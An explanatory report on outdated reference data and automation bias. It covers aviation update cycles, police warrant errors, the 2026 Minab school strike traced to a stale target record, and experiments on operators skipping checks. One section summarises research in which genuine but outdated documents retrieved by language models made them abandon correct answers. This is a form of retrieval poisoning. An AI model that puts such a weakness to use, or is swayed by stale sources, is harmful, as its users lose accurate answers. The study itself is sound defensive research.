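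| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Although the wording "no replacement recorded" was true, the models treated it much as they had treated "in force". The warning helped three of them a great deal, but it also led some to wrongly flag correct answers. Shah and colleagues tested this with answers that cited older documents that a newer one had amended but not replaced. GPT-5.5 and Gemini wrongly flagged none of these 48 answers with the unqualified record, but eight and six respectively with the warning. They seem to have gone back to ignoring the record, when it would have been better to weigh it against the texts. The sample is small and the checkers were models, but it would be worth giving human operators the same test before assuming that a notice about incomplete data is enough.

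### Fixed update cycles and withdrawn warrants

Aviation authorities publish changes to their reference data on a fixed schedule. The International Civil Aviation Organization's *Annex 15* (2018) sets common dates, 28 days apart, on which changes to routes, control zones, danger areas and similar features take effect. The organization also requires authorities to distribute the information at least 42 days in advance. Pilots, controllers and flight computers can therefore all switch to the new data on the same day, and a pilot can tell whether her database is current by checking one date. The schedule covers withdrawals as well as additions, so authorities announce a route's closure the same way as its opening.

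A current database still isn't enough for a safe flight. Authorities sometimes have to postpone a change after publishing it, as ICAO's *Regional Guidance for Postponement of Changes to Aeronautical Information* describes, so a database prepared in advance may contain a change that has not happened. Pilots learn of postponements from separate notices. The aviation magazine *Flying* reports that pilots can use some other updates as soon as they receive them, outside the 28-day cycle. The cycle's updates also include only what somebody has reported, so a new obstacle that nobody has noticed will be missing.

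Publishers of drug-interaction databases issue updates on their own schedules, and a hospital typically uses a copy that its staff or supplier must update. Two hospitals' systems can therefore show different warnings for the same pair of drugs on the same day. The doctor needs to check the version date of the copy in use, which may be much older than the publisher's latest edition, separately from the age of the patient's medication list.

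Police records of arrest warrants have often depended on one office telling another that a warrant no longer applies. In *Arizona v. Evans*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1995, an officer stopped Evans for a traffic violation, found a warrant in the computer, arrested him and then found marijuana. According to Legal Realist's summary of the case, a court had cancelled the warrant 17 days earlier, but a court employee had not updated the records. Under a model in which 3% of records go wrong each year, a 17-day-old record would have had a 99.9% chance of being correct. The risk came from a specific event, the cancellation, and from a process that did not reliably report it to the police.

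The U.S. Supreme Court's *Herring v. United States* (2009) describes the same kind of error, discovered too late. In July 2004 an investigator in Coffee County, Alabama, learned that Bennie Dean Herring had come to collect something from his impounded truck. The investigator asked the county's warrant clerk whether there was a warrant for Herring's arrest. She found none in the county's records, so she called her counterpart in neighbouring Dale County, whose computer showed an active warrant. The Coffee County clerk asked for a faxed copy. Meanwhile the investigator followed, stopped and arrested Herring, and found methamphetamine and a pistol.

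The Dale County clerk could not find the paper warrant. She phoned the court and learned that it had recalled the warrant five months earlier. This took 10 to 15 minutes, but Herring was already under arrest a few hundred yards from the sheriff's office. The missing paper was strong evidence of a recall because the office was supposed to keep a paper copy of every active warrant and throw it away once the warrant was recalled. Coffee County's search had also found no warrant, but that proved little because a neighbouring county could still have had one. The call to the court settled the matter because the court itself had recalled the warrant.

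In both cases the Court allowed prosecutors to use what the police had found. The U.S. Supreme Court said that the Coffee County officers had done nothing improper, and that the faxed confirmation had brought the error to light so quickly. That ruling concerns evidence at trial, but someone designing a check can learn from the order of events. The confirmation was a good test, but the officers arrested Herring without waiting for it. Waiting might have let him drive away, and that risk is part of the decision whether to hold.

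### Answers drawn from old documents

Many language-model systems search for documents before they answer, and those documents may be out of date. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which the right answer had changed. They selected questions that a model answered correctly by itself, then gave it a genuine but outdated document. Llama abandoned 30% of its correct answers and Qwen 37%, even though neither was told to trust the document.

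In a second experiment, on 50 of the cases, the researchers kept the document the same and changed only the date the model had to answer for. The dates alone made little difference. When the researchers also stated when the old advice had stopped applying, the two largest models switched to the new answer in at least 47 of the 50 cases. With only a publication date, readers have to work out whether the advice still holds, so a source that records when each item stopped applying is easier to use correctly.

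Those results concern models, and there is less evidence about readers. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students judged the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems. Hover and click rates on the references were below 25% for every system, yet students mostly rated their satisfaction above four out of five. The survey in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) also found that people did not consistently verify chatbot answers. Neither study tested whether readers notice an outdated source, but a reader who never opens a reference is unlikely to find out that it is outdated.

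### Checking a single record

1. Read the date of the observation. If the screen shows only when someone entered or reviewed the item, look for the note, test or report behind it. If nobody can find one, treat the age as unknown, however recent the entry looks.
2. Ask what could have changed since then. The type of fact matters, and so do events such as a hospital stay or a court hearing. Ask as well which kinds of fact the source never contains.
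3. Seek a newer observation, starting where a correction would first appear. For a warrant that is the court that issued it, and for an allergy it is the test result. If there has been no correction, go to the thing itself by asking the patient or looking at the building.
4. If no newer observation exists, or none can arrive in time, treat the item as unverified. It may still be true, but it should not count as support for the recommendation. The operator should write down that she could not confirm it, so that the next person does not mistake her note for a new observation.

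## A case of outdated reference data: the strike on a school in Minab in 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found that American forces struck the school by mistake. According to the inquiry, they had used old data that still labelled the building as part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

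Reported death tolls range from more than 150 to 182. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's reporting, puts the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Amnesty International counted 156, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 in total, but Mehr News Agency's *Iran’s military chief vows to avenge Minab martyrs blood* gives 175.

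Central Command, which runs US operations against Iran and carried out the strike, ordered a full inquiry in March. An Air Force general from outside the command submitted his report in April, but the Pentagon had not released it by late September. The public therefore knows about decisions inside the military mostly from unnamed officials, who may have reasons to blame another office. Official statements are few and give little detail. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. President Trump first blamed Iran, then said in July that nobody may ever be able to say what happened. Iran's military chief claims that the Americans knew the building was a school, but the officials who described the US inquiry called the strike a mistake.

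### How the building became a school

The building's history rests on better evidence, because anyone can inspect commercial satellite images. Images from 2013 show the building inside the Guard compound. By 2016 a fence separated the two, and the building had its own entrance. The New York Times also found that watchtowers had disappeared, three public entrances had opened, and the site now had blue and pink walls and a sports field painted on the asphalt. Officials briefed on the inquiry did not know exactly when the school opened.

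The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps US commands develop targets, still labelled the building as a military target when it passed the data to Central Command. Analysts were probably right when they first applied that label, but it had since gone out of date. To find the error, someone had to compare the image behind the label with a newer image of the same building.

It mattered that the comparison was of the building rather than the whole site, because the rest of the compound was still a base. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that blasts hit at least five buildings there. An officer who checked whether the Guard had a base on that block would have correctly found that it did, but learned nothing about the school.

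The main US target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Its successor, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported long-standing deficiencies. During operations in Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old. The old intelligence on Iran came from both databases, according to Straight Arrow News, so the newer software did not guarantee newer information.

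The DIA had also concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea more than on Iran's navy. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, reports CNN's finding that analysts updated mobile and higher-threat sites first and left many fixed sites unverified. Much of the intelligence on the opening targets was more than 10 years old.

That order makes sense for an officer who wants to be sure of hitting something, because a missile launcher may have moved since the last image, but it protects civilians poorly. A building's coordinates stay the same when its occupants change, so a record with the correct location can still list the wrong occupants.

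### The analyst's note of 2019

At least one analyst noticed that the site had changed. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), another reprint from Bloomberg, reports that the analyst recorded the changes in a digital tool in 2019. The tool had no link to the official target database, and nobody passed the information to commanders. People familiar with the matter said that the analyst had remarked on changes at the site. The analyst may not have recognised a school, but even a report of new walls and entrances was reason enough to recheck what the building was used for.

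The useful check here would have been to search every tool by the building's coordinates for notes more recent than the last observation in the target record. According to The Decoder, at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one, so a search of the official database alone would have missed any notes in those two.

Officials reviewed the building several more times after 2019, but nobody updated the database. In a July 2026 letter to the defence secretary, US senator Kaine (2026) wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". He asked what procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target, and what happens to the target after they do.

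It is unclear what these reviews involved. If the reviewers looked at new images and missed the changes, they needed to see an older image next to the new one. If they only reopened the record, the reviews added no newer observation of the building.

Old imagery may have contributed to the mistake, but its age does not fully explain it. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report from June that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. Those images would date from 2019, yet a commercial image from 2018 already showed painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Perhaps the officials' images were older than reported or less clear than the commercial one. Or perhaps the school was visible and nobody recognised it, in which case a newer image alone might not have helped. A reviewer has to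 check what a building is used for as well as whether it is still there.

### From the target record to the approved strike

In late February the administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Guard's naval division was high on Central Command's list. Staff entered the school's uncorrected record and other potential targets into the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data sources and helps officers choose targets and plan strikes. The Los Angeles Times reports that the school was one of the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing target lists had taken hours in past conflicts, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes.

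The recommendation was therefore to strike the building as a Guard facility. Because the recommendation came from the DIA's record, that record could not be used to check it.

According to The New York Times, when the DIA's data are old, intelligence officers should normally update and verify the target with independent imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies and examines satellite imagery. People briefed on the preliminary findings did not know why nobody had done this. Delo's *Zastareli podatki krivi za napad na iransko šolo*, a Slovenian article based on CNN's reporting, mentions recent images, from December 2025, that showed several people in the school's yard. People in a yard could be soldiers, so the reviewer would also have had to consider the painted walls, the play markings and the separate entrances.

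An officer could also have checked the target against public sources, without access to secret imagery. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, notes that the school had been online for years. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites a Reuters finding that the school appeared in a scan of Iranian business listings. A match between the target's coordinates and such a listing would not have proved that the building was still a school on the day of the strike, but it would have contradicted the record strongly enough to justify a hold.

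Former military leaders told Albergotti that reviewers would normally recheck the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they noticed an anomaly, they could ask for a computer comparison of older and newer images. But nothing looks anomalous to a reviewer who sees only the old information, so they may never ask for the comparison. It has to run automatically on old records to catch changes that nobody suspects. Nobody has publicly confirmed whether this pre-strike review took place for the school.

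US procedure also includes target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. The Decoder describes it as optional, but a former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it for strikes on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used this process. Just Security says the military's joint targeting doctrine requires current data and a review of intelligence from all sources. If that reading is right, commanders could skip formal vetting but still had to make sure the data were current.

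Lawyers, imagery specialists and commanders normally take part in later stages of approval. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg's reporting, says confidence in the military label stayed high as the target moved through the stages. That confidence would have been better justified if each stage had used different evidence. A lawyer can correctly conclude that a Guard facility is a lawful target without establishing that the building is a Guard facility. The legal review needed to compare the description in the file with evidence of how the building was being used.

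Central Command's civilian-harm team might have supplied that evidence, because its work included mapping the civilians and civilian buildings around a target. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts had reduced the team from 10 people to one, and it did not review the site. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine in recent years. Officials said there was no review partly because of the cuts and partly because of a decision to keep the team out of planning. According to the Los Angeles Times, it is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the site. If the team had relied only on the DIA's labels, it would probably have repeated the mistake.

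### The warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed

The most serious allegation is that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about severely outdated intelligence and approved strikes anyway, including the one that hit the school. CNN reported this in July 2026, and Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* restates it. Three unnamed sources described the decision. Two of them said that the commanders acted for "expediency" as they rushed to provide targets, and that this contributed directly to the strike. The White House and Central Command neither confirmed nor denied the report, and both referred to the continuing inquiry.

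If the account is right, the commanders knew enough to hold the target until someone had looked again, even if they didn't know that the building was a school. They knew from the warning that the label was unverified, and the next step was to compare it with a recent image. With so much old data on the list, they may also have seen so many warnings that they gave each one little attention.

The reports of high confidence and of ignored warnings can both be true. An analyst may have had good reasons to be confident in the label when the building was still part of the base. That confidence rating would reflect the evidence at the time, and the system would still show the same rating years later unless someone had designed it to lower ratings as they age.

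If an analyst needs 15 minutes to compare an old image of a target with a new one, checking 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or just over three working days for ten analysts. The real task would have been larger, because some targets contain several buildings and some images are hard to interpret. A command short of time could still have started with the fixed sites that carried warnings and had no recent image, and left any building it could not verify off the target list.

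NDTV reports that Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that hurrying to hit planned targets differs from responding to an attack without time to plan. The United States chose when to begin the war. Commanders under orders to meet that date had less freedom, but they could have postponed the strike on one building without postponing the campaign. The building would still have been there the next day, although they might have lost the advantage of surprise.

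This kind of failure can happen without modern software, as the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows. According to The New York Times, the CIA used outdated maps and wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. The strike killed three people. In Minab, too, several offices shared responsibility for the same facts. Central Command was responsible for checking what it received from the DIA, but when several offices might make a check, one named person needs to be responsible for making it.

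### The dispute over AI

Many critics first suspected AI, partly because the military was using Anthropic's language model Claude with Maven. Reports differ on what Claude did. The Decoder cites earlier reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that it helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets, while Albergotti says it scans and summarises documents. None of these reports establishes that Claude chose the school.

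In March, Albergotti reported for the news site Semafor that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed human analysts for missing changes in satellite images, and for either missing public information about the school or failing to enter it in the database. Officials told the New York Times the same month that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti also argued that AI would be unlikely to make such a mistake because it can take in far more information than people. That may be true of software that searches public sources and compares images, but Maven received the stale record and still recommended the site.

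Officials who took part in the inquiry said some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven, according to a September 2026 Bloomberg report reprinted in the Los Angeles Times. These staff expected it to flag stale information and inconsistencies, though it is not clear why. A Palantir spokesperson said the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. They added that people who use such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

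These accounts mostly concern different questions. Semafor's sources explain where the wrong label came from, and Bloomberg's help explain why nobody caught it. Palantir could be right that the government was responsible for the data even if staff checked less because they thought the software was checking. Anyone who assumed a record was current because Maven had not flagged it would have made an omission error. Approving the recommended strike was a commission error, whatever the reason.

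The evidence does not show how much difference Maven made. The officials described an expectation among some staff, but did not say how many of them would have looked at newer images without the software. The shortage of time and the bypassed warnings could have led to the same result even if staff had used paper lists. Just Security suggested in March that if Maven used old target labels without verifying them, it may have "laundered" the error by giving it an appearance of analytical confidence. Bloomberg later reported that the uncorrected label did go into Maven, but it is still conjecture that seeing it there made reviewers more confident.

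The New Indian Express reports that Cooper has said the military's AI systems help people process information quickly and that humans make the final decisions about what to strike. Nothing published so far contradicts this. But the person making the final decision can correct an outdated record only if she has newer evidence or time to look for it.

### What changed after the strike

The military normally assesses the damage from a notable strike in three stages. Within a week of the Minab strike, the first two had indicated that the United States was responsible. Cohen reports that the DIA almost always carries out the third, a wider review of imagery and other intelligence, but had not begun it by early July because nobody had ordered it. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace this review. Sources also said that Central Command let only a handful of officers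 see what the inquiry had learned from interviews, although commanders still launching strikes could have used those findings to avoid similar mistakes.

Outside bodies judged the failure to verify the target more harshly. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions. United Nations investigators said in September that the failure "went beyond negligence" and that there were reasonable grounds to conclude the strike was a war crime. Just Security had argued in March that a war crimes case was unlikely to succeed without evidence of intent, or evidence that commanders had been specifically warned of the misclassification. CNN's later report makes the question of warnings more important, although a warning that a record is old would not tell commanders that the building is a school.

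Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. Central Command has also added more open-source data about civilian activity and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies. Outsiders cannot tell how well the new functions work without knowing how many errors they missed and how many correct records they flagged.

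Open-source data would have been useful in Minab because they did not come from the DIA's record, but they will be less useful for a school that has never appeared online. The AI check of a building's use can also help if it examines recent images and does not take the old target label as evidence. Neither change prevents a commander from bypassing a warning. To prevent that, the new refresh procedures would have to block an unverified target until someone has resolved the doubt.

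Maven still cannot correct the official intelligence databases. If an analyst uses it to discover that a building has become a school, someone must also update the record in MIDB or MARS. Otherwise the old label may reappear the next time an officer draws a target list from them, just as cleared penicillin allergies have reappeared in patients' records. Some defence officials and outside experts told Bloomberg that they still fear deadly errors from outdated intelligence.

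## Carrying out the check: how much operators look up and what that catches

The published accounts of the Minab strike do not establish which images the reviewers opened or how long they looked at them. In a laboratory, researchers can hide each piece of reference data behind a click and log every click. They can also make the system give wrong advice at a chosen moment and count how many people follow it. Such experiments show that people often skip the lookup that would expose an error, and that many who do check the data still miss the error.

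### A life-support plant with hidden readings

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used a simulated plant that normally regulates the oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity in a space capsule by itself. Nine faults can disrupt it, such as a leaking valve or a defective sensor. When one occurs, an alarm comes on, and the operator has to identify the fault and send the matching repair order. The repair takes a minute, and a wrong order leaves the fault in place.

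An automated aid displays a diagnosis of the fault as soon as the alarm comes on. The operator can check it against tank levels, flow rates and history graphs, which are accurate even when the diagnosis is wrong. Each reading is hidden until she clicks on it, and then appears for 10 seconds. She has to divide her time between checking and two other tasks, which are recording the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicking on an icon that appears about twice a minute.

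Each fault has its own symptoms, so the researchers could list in advance the readings needed to confirm each diagnosis. Their main measure was the share of these readings that a participant opened between the alarm and the first repair order. For the most complicated faults, the list also included two adjustments to the plant, because only the plant's response could tell one fault from another.

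The first experiment had 56 engineering students, who learned the plant in a four-and-a-half-hour session and passed a test on it. Fourteen then worked without an aid, and the other 42 used one of three versions of it. One gave only a diagnosis, another added a list of actions, and the most automated also carried out those actions once the student confirmed the diagnosis. The researchers told these 42 students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly, then misdiagnosed the next.

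On average, the students opened 93.5% of the necessary readings, and this share held steady over two hours of work with the aid. They did open fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, which Manzey and colleagues regard as learning to check efficiently. Even so, 18 of the 42 followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the fault correctly, so it was not especially hard to diagnose. The three versions of the aid did not differ significantly in how many students they misled.

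Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened everything they needed to see that it was wrong, and seven had skipped part of the check. Earlier experiments with similar tasks had suggested that skipped checks were the main problem. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found in 2008 that 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and in another experiment that year 75% did. According to Manzey and colleagues, most of the people who erred in both experiments had skipped some of the necessary information.

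### What operators learn from meeting a failure

The second experiment tested whether people check better after they have seen the aid fail. All 88 students used the most automated aid. Half of them received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid was then right either five or 20 times, depending on the group, before it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen an earlier failure followed that final diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had.

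In the longer sessions, the students who had met a failure also opened more of the necessary readings (97.4%, compared with 92.0% for the others). Their trust in the aid dropped sharply after the early failure and recovered slowly as the aid gave correct diagnoses, but they kept checking as thoroughly as before. An organisation that surveys its staff about trust could therefore conclude that they have become careless even though their checking has not changed.

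A longer run of correct diagnoses did not make students more likely to follow the wrong one. Among students who had not experienced a failure, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20. These groups are too small to show that a long record of success is harmless, and a two-hour session cannot show how people check after years of use.

Training with failures seems to teach people to look for the kind of failure they have met. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, describes an experiment in which 24 people trained on a similar plant. Some experienced faults during training for which the aid raised no alarm, while the others only heard that failures might occur. Those who had experienced missed alarms watched the plant more carefully and made fewer omission errors. But they checked the aid's diagnoses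 no more thoroughly than the others and made as many commission errors. On this evidence, a hospital that wants doctors to catch false alerts should include them in training, along with dangerous prescriptions for which no alert appears.

Researchers disagree about how much such training can achieve. In their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Lyell and colleagues list exposure to failures among the remedies that have had little success. Manzey and colleagues consider it potentially effective. The drop from nine errors to two in their data supports this view, but the difference is seven people, and the students had encountered a failure that same day. Verbal warnings have a weaker record. All the aided students in the first experiment had been warned, and more than two in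 five still followed the wrong diagnosis.

### Looking up medicines before prescribing

The plant's readings clearly contradicted the wrong diagnosis, but the information in a drug handbook takes more interpretation. Lyell and colleagues built a simulated prescribing system in which 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree worked through nine patient histories, each with a list of medicines to prescribe. One medicine on each list was dangerous for that patient. A pharmacist rated one of the nine errors potentially lethal, five serious and three significant.

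Each student worked through three histories under each of three conditions. In the first, the software gave no alerts, and the students knew that it was switched off. In the second, it correctly warned about the dangerous medicine. In the third, it failed to warn about the dangerous medicine and raised a false alert about a safe one. The researchers told the students that alerts were occasionally wrong, and that they should always check the handbook and believe it if the two disagreed.

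| Share of histories in which students | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out the safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts prevented most of the dangerous prescriptions. With incorrect alerts, the students did much worse than with no software, although the handbook was one click away in every condition. The 8.3% who prescribed the dangerous medicine despite a correct alert often explained that the patient took it regularly or needed it for a certain medical condition, but neither reason shows that it was safe. Students who overrode a false alert often cited the handbook instead.

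Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, then analysed which handbook pages the same students had opened. They left out one history in each condition, in which the experimenters had interrupted students reading the handbook.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the page on the dangerous medicine | 47.1% | 44.2% | 15.4% |
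| Prescribed it after opening the page | 35.4% | 7.5% | 45.9% |
| Prescribed it without opening the page | 57.5% | 9.0% | 82.8% |

Students who received incorrect alerts opened the page they most needed only a third as often as those without alerts. They still used the handbook, opening the page on the falsely alerted medicine in 48.9% of cases. The alert seems to have drawn their attention to the wrong medicine, and after dealing with it, most did not look up the others. When an alert appears, a doctor therefore needs to check the rest of the prescription too.

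Students wrongly left out the falsely alerted medicine in 45.9% of cases when they opened its page, compared with 82.8% when they did not. By coincidence, these are the same percentages as for the dangerous medicine. If lookups in practice worked as well as they did here, took 30 seconds each, and one alert in ten was false, a doctor who looked up every alert would spend about nine minutes for each false alert she rejected. But some students rejected the alert without opening the page. The figure rises to more than 13 minutes if we count only the additional rejections among those who opened it.

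Students chose whether to open a page, so the lookups may not be the only reason that those who opened it made fewer errors. More careful or knowledgeable students may have looked up more and made fewer errors for other reasons. Some may have opened the page because they already doubted the alert. Lyell and colleagues think it very likely that reduced checking caused errors. The evidence that incorrect alerts reduced checking of the dangerous medicine is firmer, because every student worked in all the conditions and the researchers randomised which histories appeared in each.

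Even if the link is entirely causal, fewer lookups explain only part of the harm. In the histories without interruptions, students prescribed the dangerous medicine in 47% of cases without alerts and 77% with incorrect ones, a difference of 30 percentage points. If the students with incorrect alerts had opened the page as often as those without alerts, with the error rates in the table unchanged, the 77% would have fallen to about 65%. Applying the lower lookup rate to the students without alerts raises their 47% to about 54%. Fewer lookups therefore account for roughly 7 to 12 of the 30 points. The rest comes from higher error rates among both the students who opened the page and those who did not.

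### Looking but not seeing

Eleven engineering students opened every necessary reading and still followed the wrong diagnosis. They spent about as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right, while students who rejected the diagnosis slowed down when the readings did not fit it. This suggested that the 11 had clicked through the readings without taking them in, rather than weighing the contradiction and dismissing it.

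To test this, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation in the second experiment as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and asked what the student had opened and what the readings had shown. Eleven of the 88 students had followed the wrong diagnosis, six after an incomplete check and five after a complete one. Four of those five could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal, which would have fit the diagnosis, but the reading on their screens had been much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could not clearly explain why he had followed it. Among the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the necessary readings.

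The prescribing results are weaker evidence of automation bias than the plant results. After incorrect alerts, 46% of the students who opened the page on the dangerous medicine still prescribed it, but 35% did the same when there were no alerts at all. Those students had no automated advice to distract them, so they must have overlooked or misunderstood the handbook's warning, or failed to connect it with the patient. Only the difference between the two rates could be an effect of the software, and the comparison is rough because students opened the page in just 37 of the 240 cases with incorrect alerts. In the plant, students without an aid rarely misread the fault, so automation is a more convincing explanation there. Before an investigator attributes an overlooked warning to automation bias, she needs to know how often people overlook it without automated advice.

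The two causes need different remedies. If people misunderstand the handbook page even without software, its publisher can make the warning clearer, but that may not be enough if they misunderstand it only when an alert is on the screen. A separate analysis that Lyell and colleagues cite suggests that lack of effort explains some cases. Students who missed the dangerous medicine had experienced less mental load than those who caught it, but students who followed false alerts showed no such difference.

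A log of opened pages can show that someone skipped a check, but 11 of the 18 students who ordered the wrong repair in the first plant experiment would have passed an audit based on such a log. Adding the time spent on each page helps a little. Students who followed a false alert spent 23.6% of their working time in the handbook, compared with 29.7% for those who did not follow it. These group averages are too close together to identify a single careless check. A long viewing time may also mean only that the page stayed open while a doctor answered the phone.

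Asking operators what they saw is more informative. If the repair form had required the nitrogen flow, the three students who remembered it as normal would have either gone back to look or entered a value the software could flag as wrong. The entry has to come from the reference data, not the recommendation. A box labelled "diagnosis checked" would have given the auditor no more information than the log did.

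### How many steps a check takes

Verification complexity is the amount of work a check takes, including the number of steps and the mental effort of combining what they show. Lyell and Coiera proposed it to explain why some experiments found automation bias in people with a single task and others did not. Many researchers had held that the bias occurs only when people have several tasks at once. Lyell and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because of how hard it was to verify that the automation was working correctly. On this view, a person with one task that is hard to check may be as vulnerable as a person with several that are easy to check.

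The plant experiment fits this explanation. Students completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when a diagnosis took two readings to confirm, 93.1% when it took three or four, and 91.1% when it took two readings and two adjustments to the plant.

These averages make the hard checks look better than they were, because one missing step can leave an error undiscovered. If students skipped steps independently, they completed about 95% of the two-step checks (0.976²) but only 69% of the four-step checks (0.911⁴). If every incomplete four-step check lacked exactly the two adjustments, the second figure would be 82%. An organisation that measures checking should therefore report the share of checks completed as well as the average share of steps completed.

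Users of the most automated aid cut the hardest checks short more than the others did. They mostly opened the readings but skipped the adjustments. This version of the aid also controlled the plant during repairs, so its users never had to make such adjustments after confirming a diagnosis. People may be more likely to skip a step in a check if that step uses a skill the automation has taken over.

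An easy prescribing history listed three medicines and three other facts about the patient, such as an allergy, a disease or a test result. A hard one listed eight medicines and nine other facts. To check everything, a student had to open each medicine's page and compare that medicine with every other medicine and fact in the history.

| | Easy history | Hard history |
|---|---|---|
| Handbook pages to open | 3 | 8 |
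| Pairs of medicines to compare | 3 | 28 |
| Medicines to compare with other facts | 3 × 3 = 9 | 8 × 9 = 72 |
| Total comparisons | 12 | 100 |

The hard history requires fewer than three times as many lookups but more than eight times as many comparisons. Experienced doctors can rule out many of these pairs at a glance, so the count is an upper limit for them. Because comparisons increase faster than lookups, the number of pages opened is a poor measure of a novice's work.

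The students spent less time in the handbook per medicine when the history was hard. In histories where they used the handbook, they spent an average of 33.6% of their time in it when the history was easy and 19.5% when it was hard. Multiplying these shares by the median times for the whole task, 2 minutes 45 seconds and 5 minutes 25 seconds, gives a rough estimate of 55 seconds in the handbook for an easy history and 63 for a hard one, or about 18 and eight seconds per listed medicine.

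Nevertheless, students made no more errors in the hard histories. With incorrect alerts, they prescribed the dangerous medicine in 79% of the easy histories and 75% of the hard ones. Without any alerts, they missed nearly half of the dangerous medicines in both kinds of history. Lyell and colleagues suspect that the two kinds did not differ enough to affect the error rate. Perhaps even three medicines were too many for inexperienced students to check properly. So there is good evidence that people check less as checking gets harder, but these experiments do not show that they accept more wrong advice as a result.

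### How people check answers from AI

Chatbot users usually have neither the task training nor the clear instructions to check that the engineering and medical students had. In Ouyang and Narechania's experiment, even the most-checked chat system, ChatGPT, had a hover rate of only about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Hovering over a reference shows a short preview, while clicking opens the source. People hovered more often than they clicked on every system, so counting hovers as checks would overstate how often they read the evidence. People also tended to accept answers unchecked from systems such as Qwen, whose references were less accurate.

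*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) points out that cited sources should make checking easier because the reader does not have to search for them. It warns that an explanation, by contrast, may make an answer feel complete without making it any easier to evaluate. The paper also observes that researchers often ask people how they checked when they could record what people did. Self-reports and logs need to be compared with each other, since people can misremember what they did, as the students did with the nitrogen flow.

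*The Decision to Verify* (2026) recorded how often people checked a chatbot against other sources and whether those sources were AI systems. The distinction matters because a second chatbot may share the first one's errors. The experiment also found that much of the variation in behaviour came from differences between individuals. The medical students varied similarly. Of the 120 students, 34 opened at least one handbook page in every history and 11 never opened any, so a department's average can hide a few people who check nothing.

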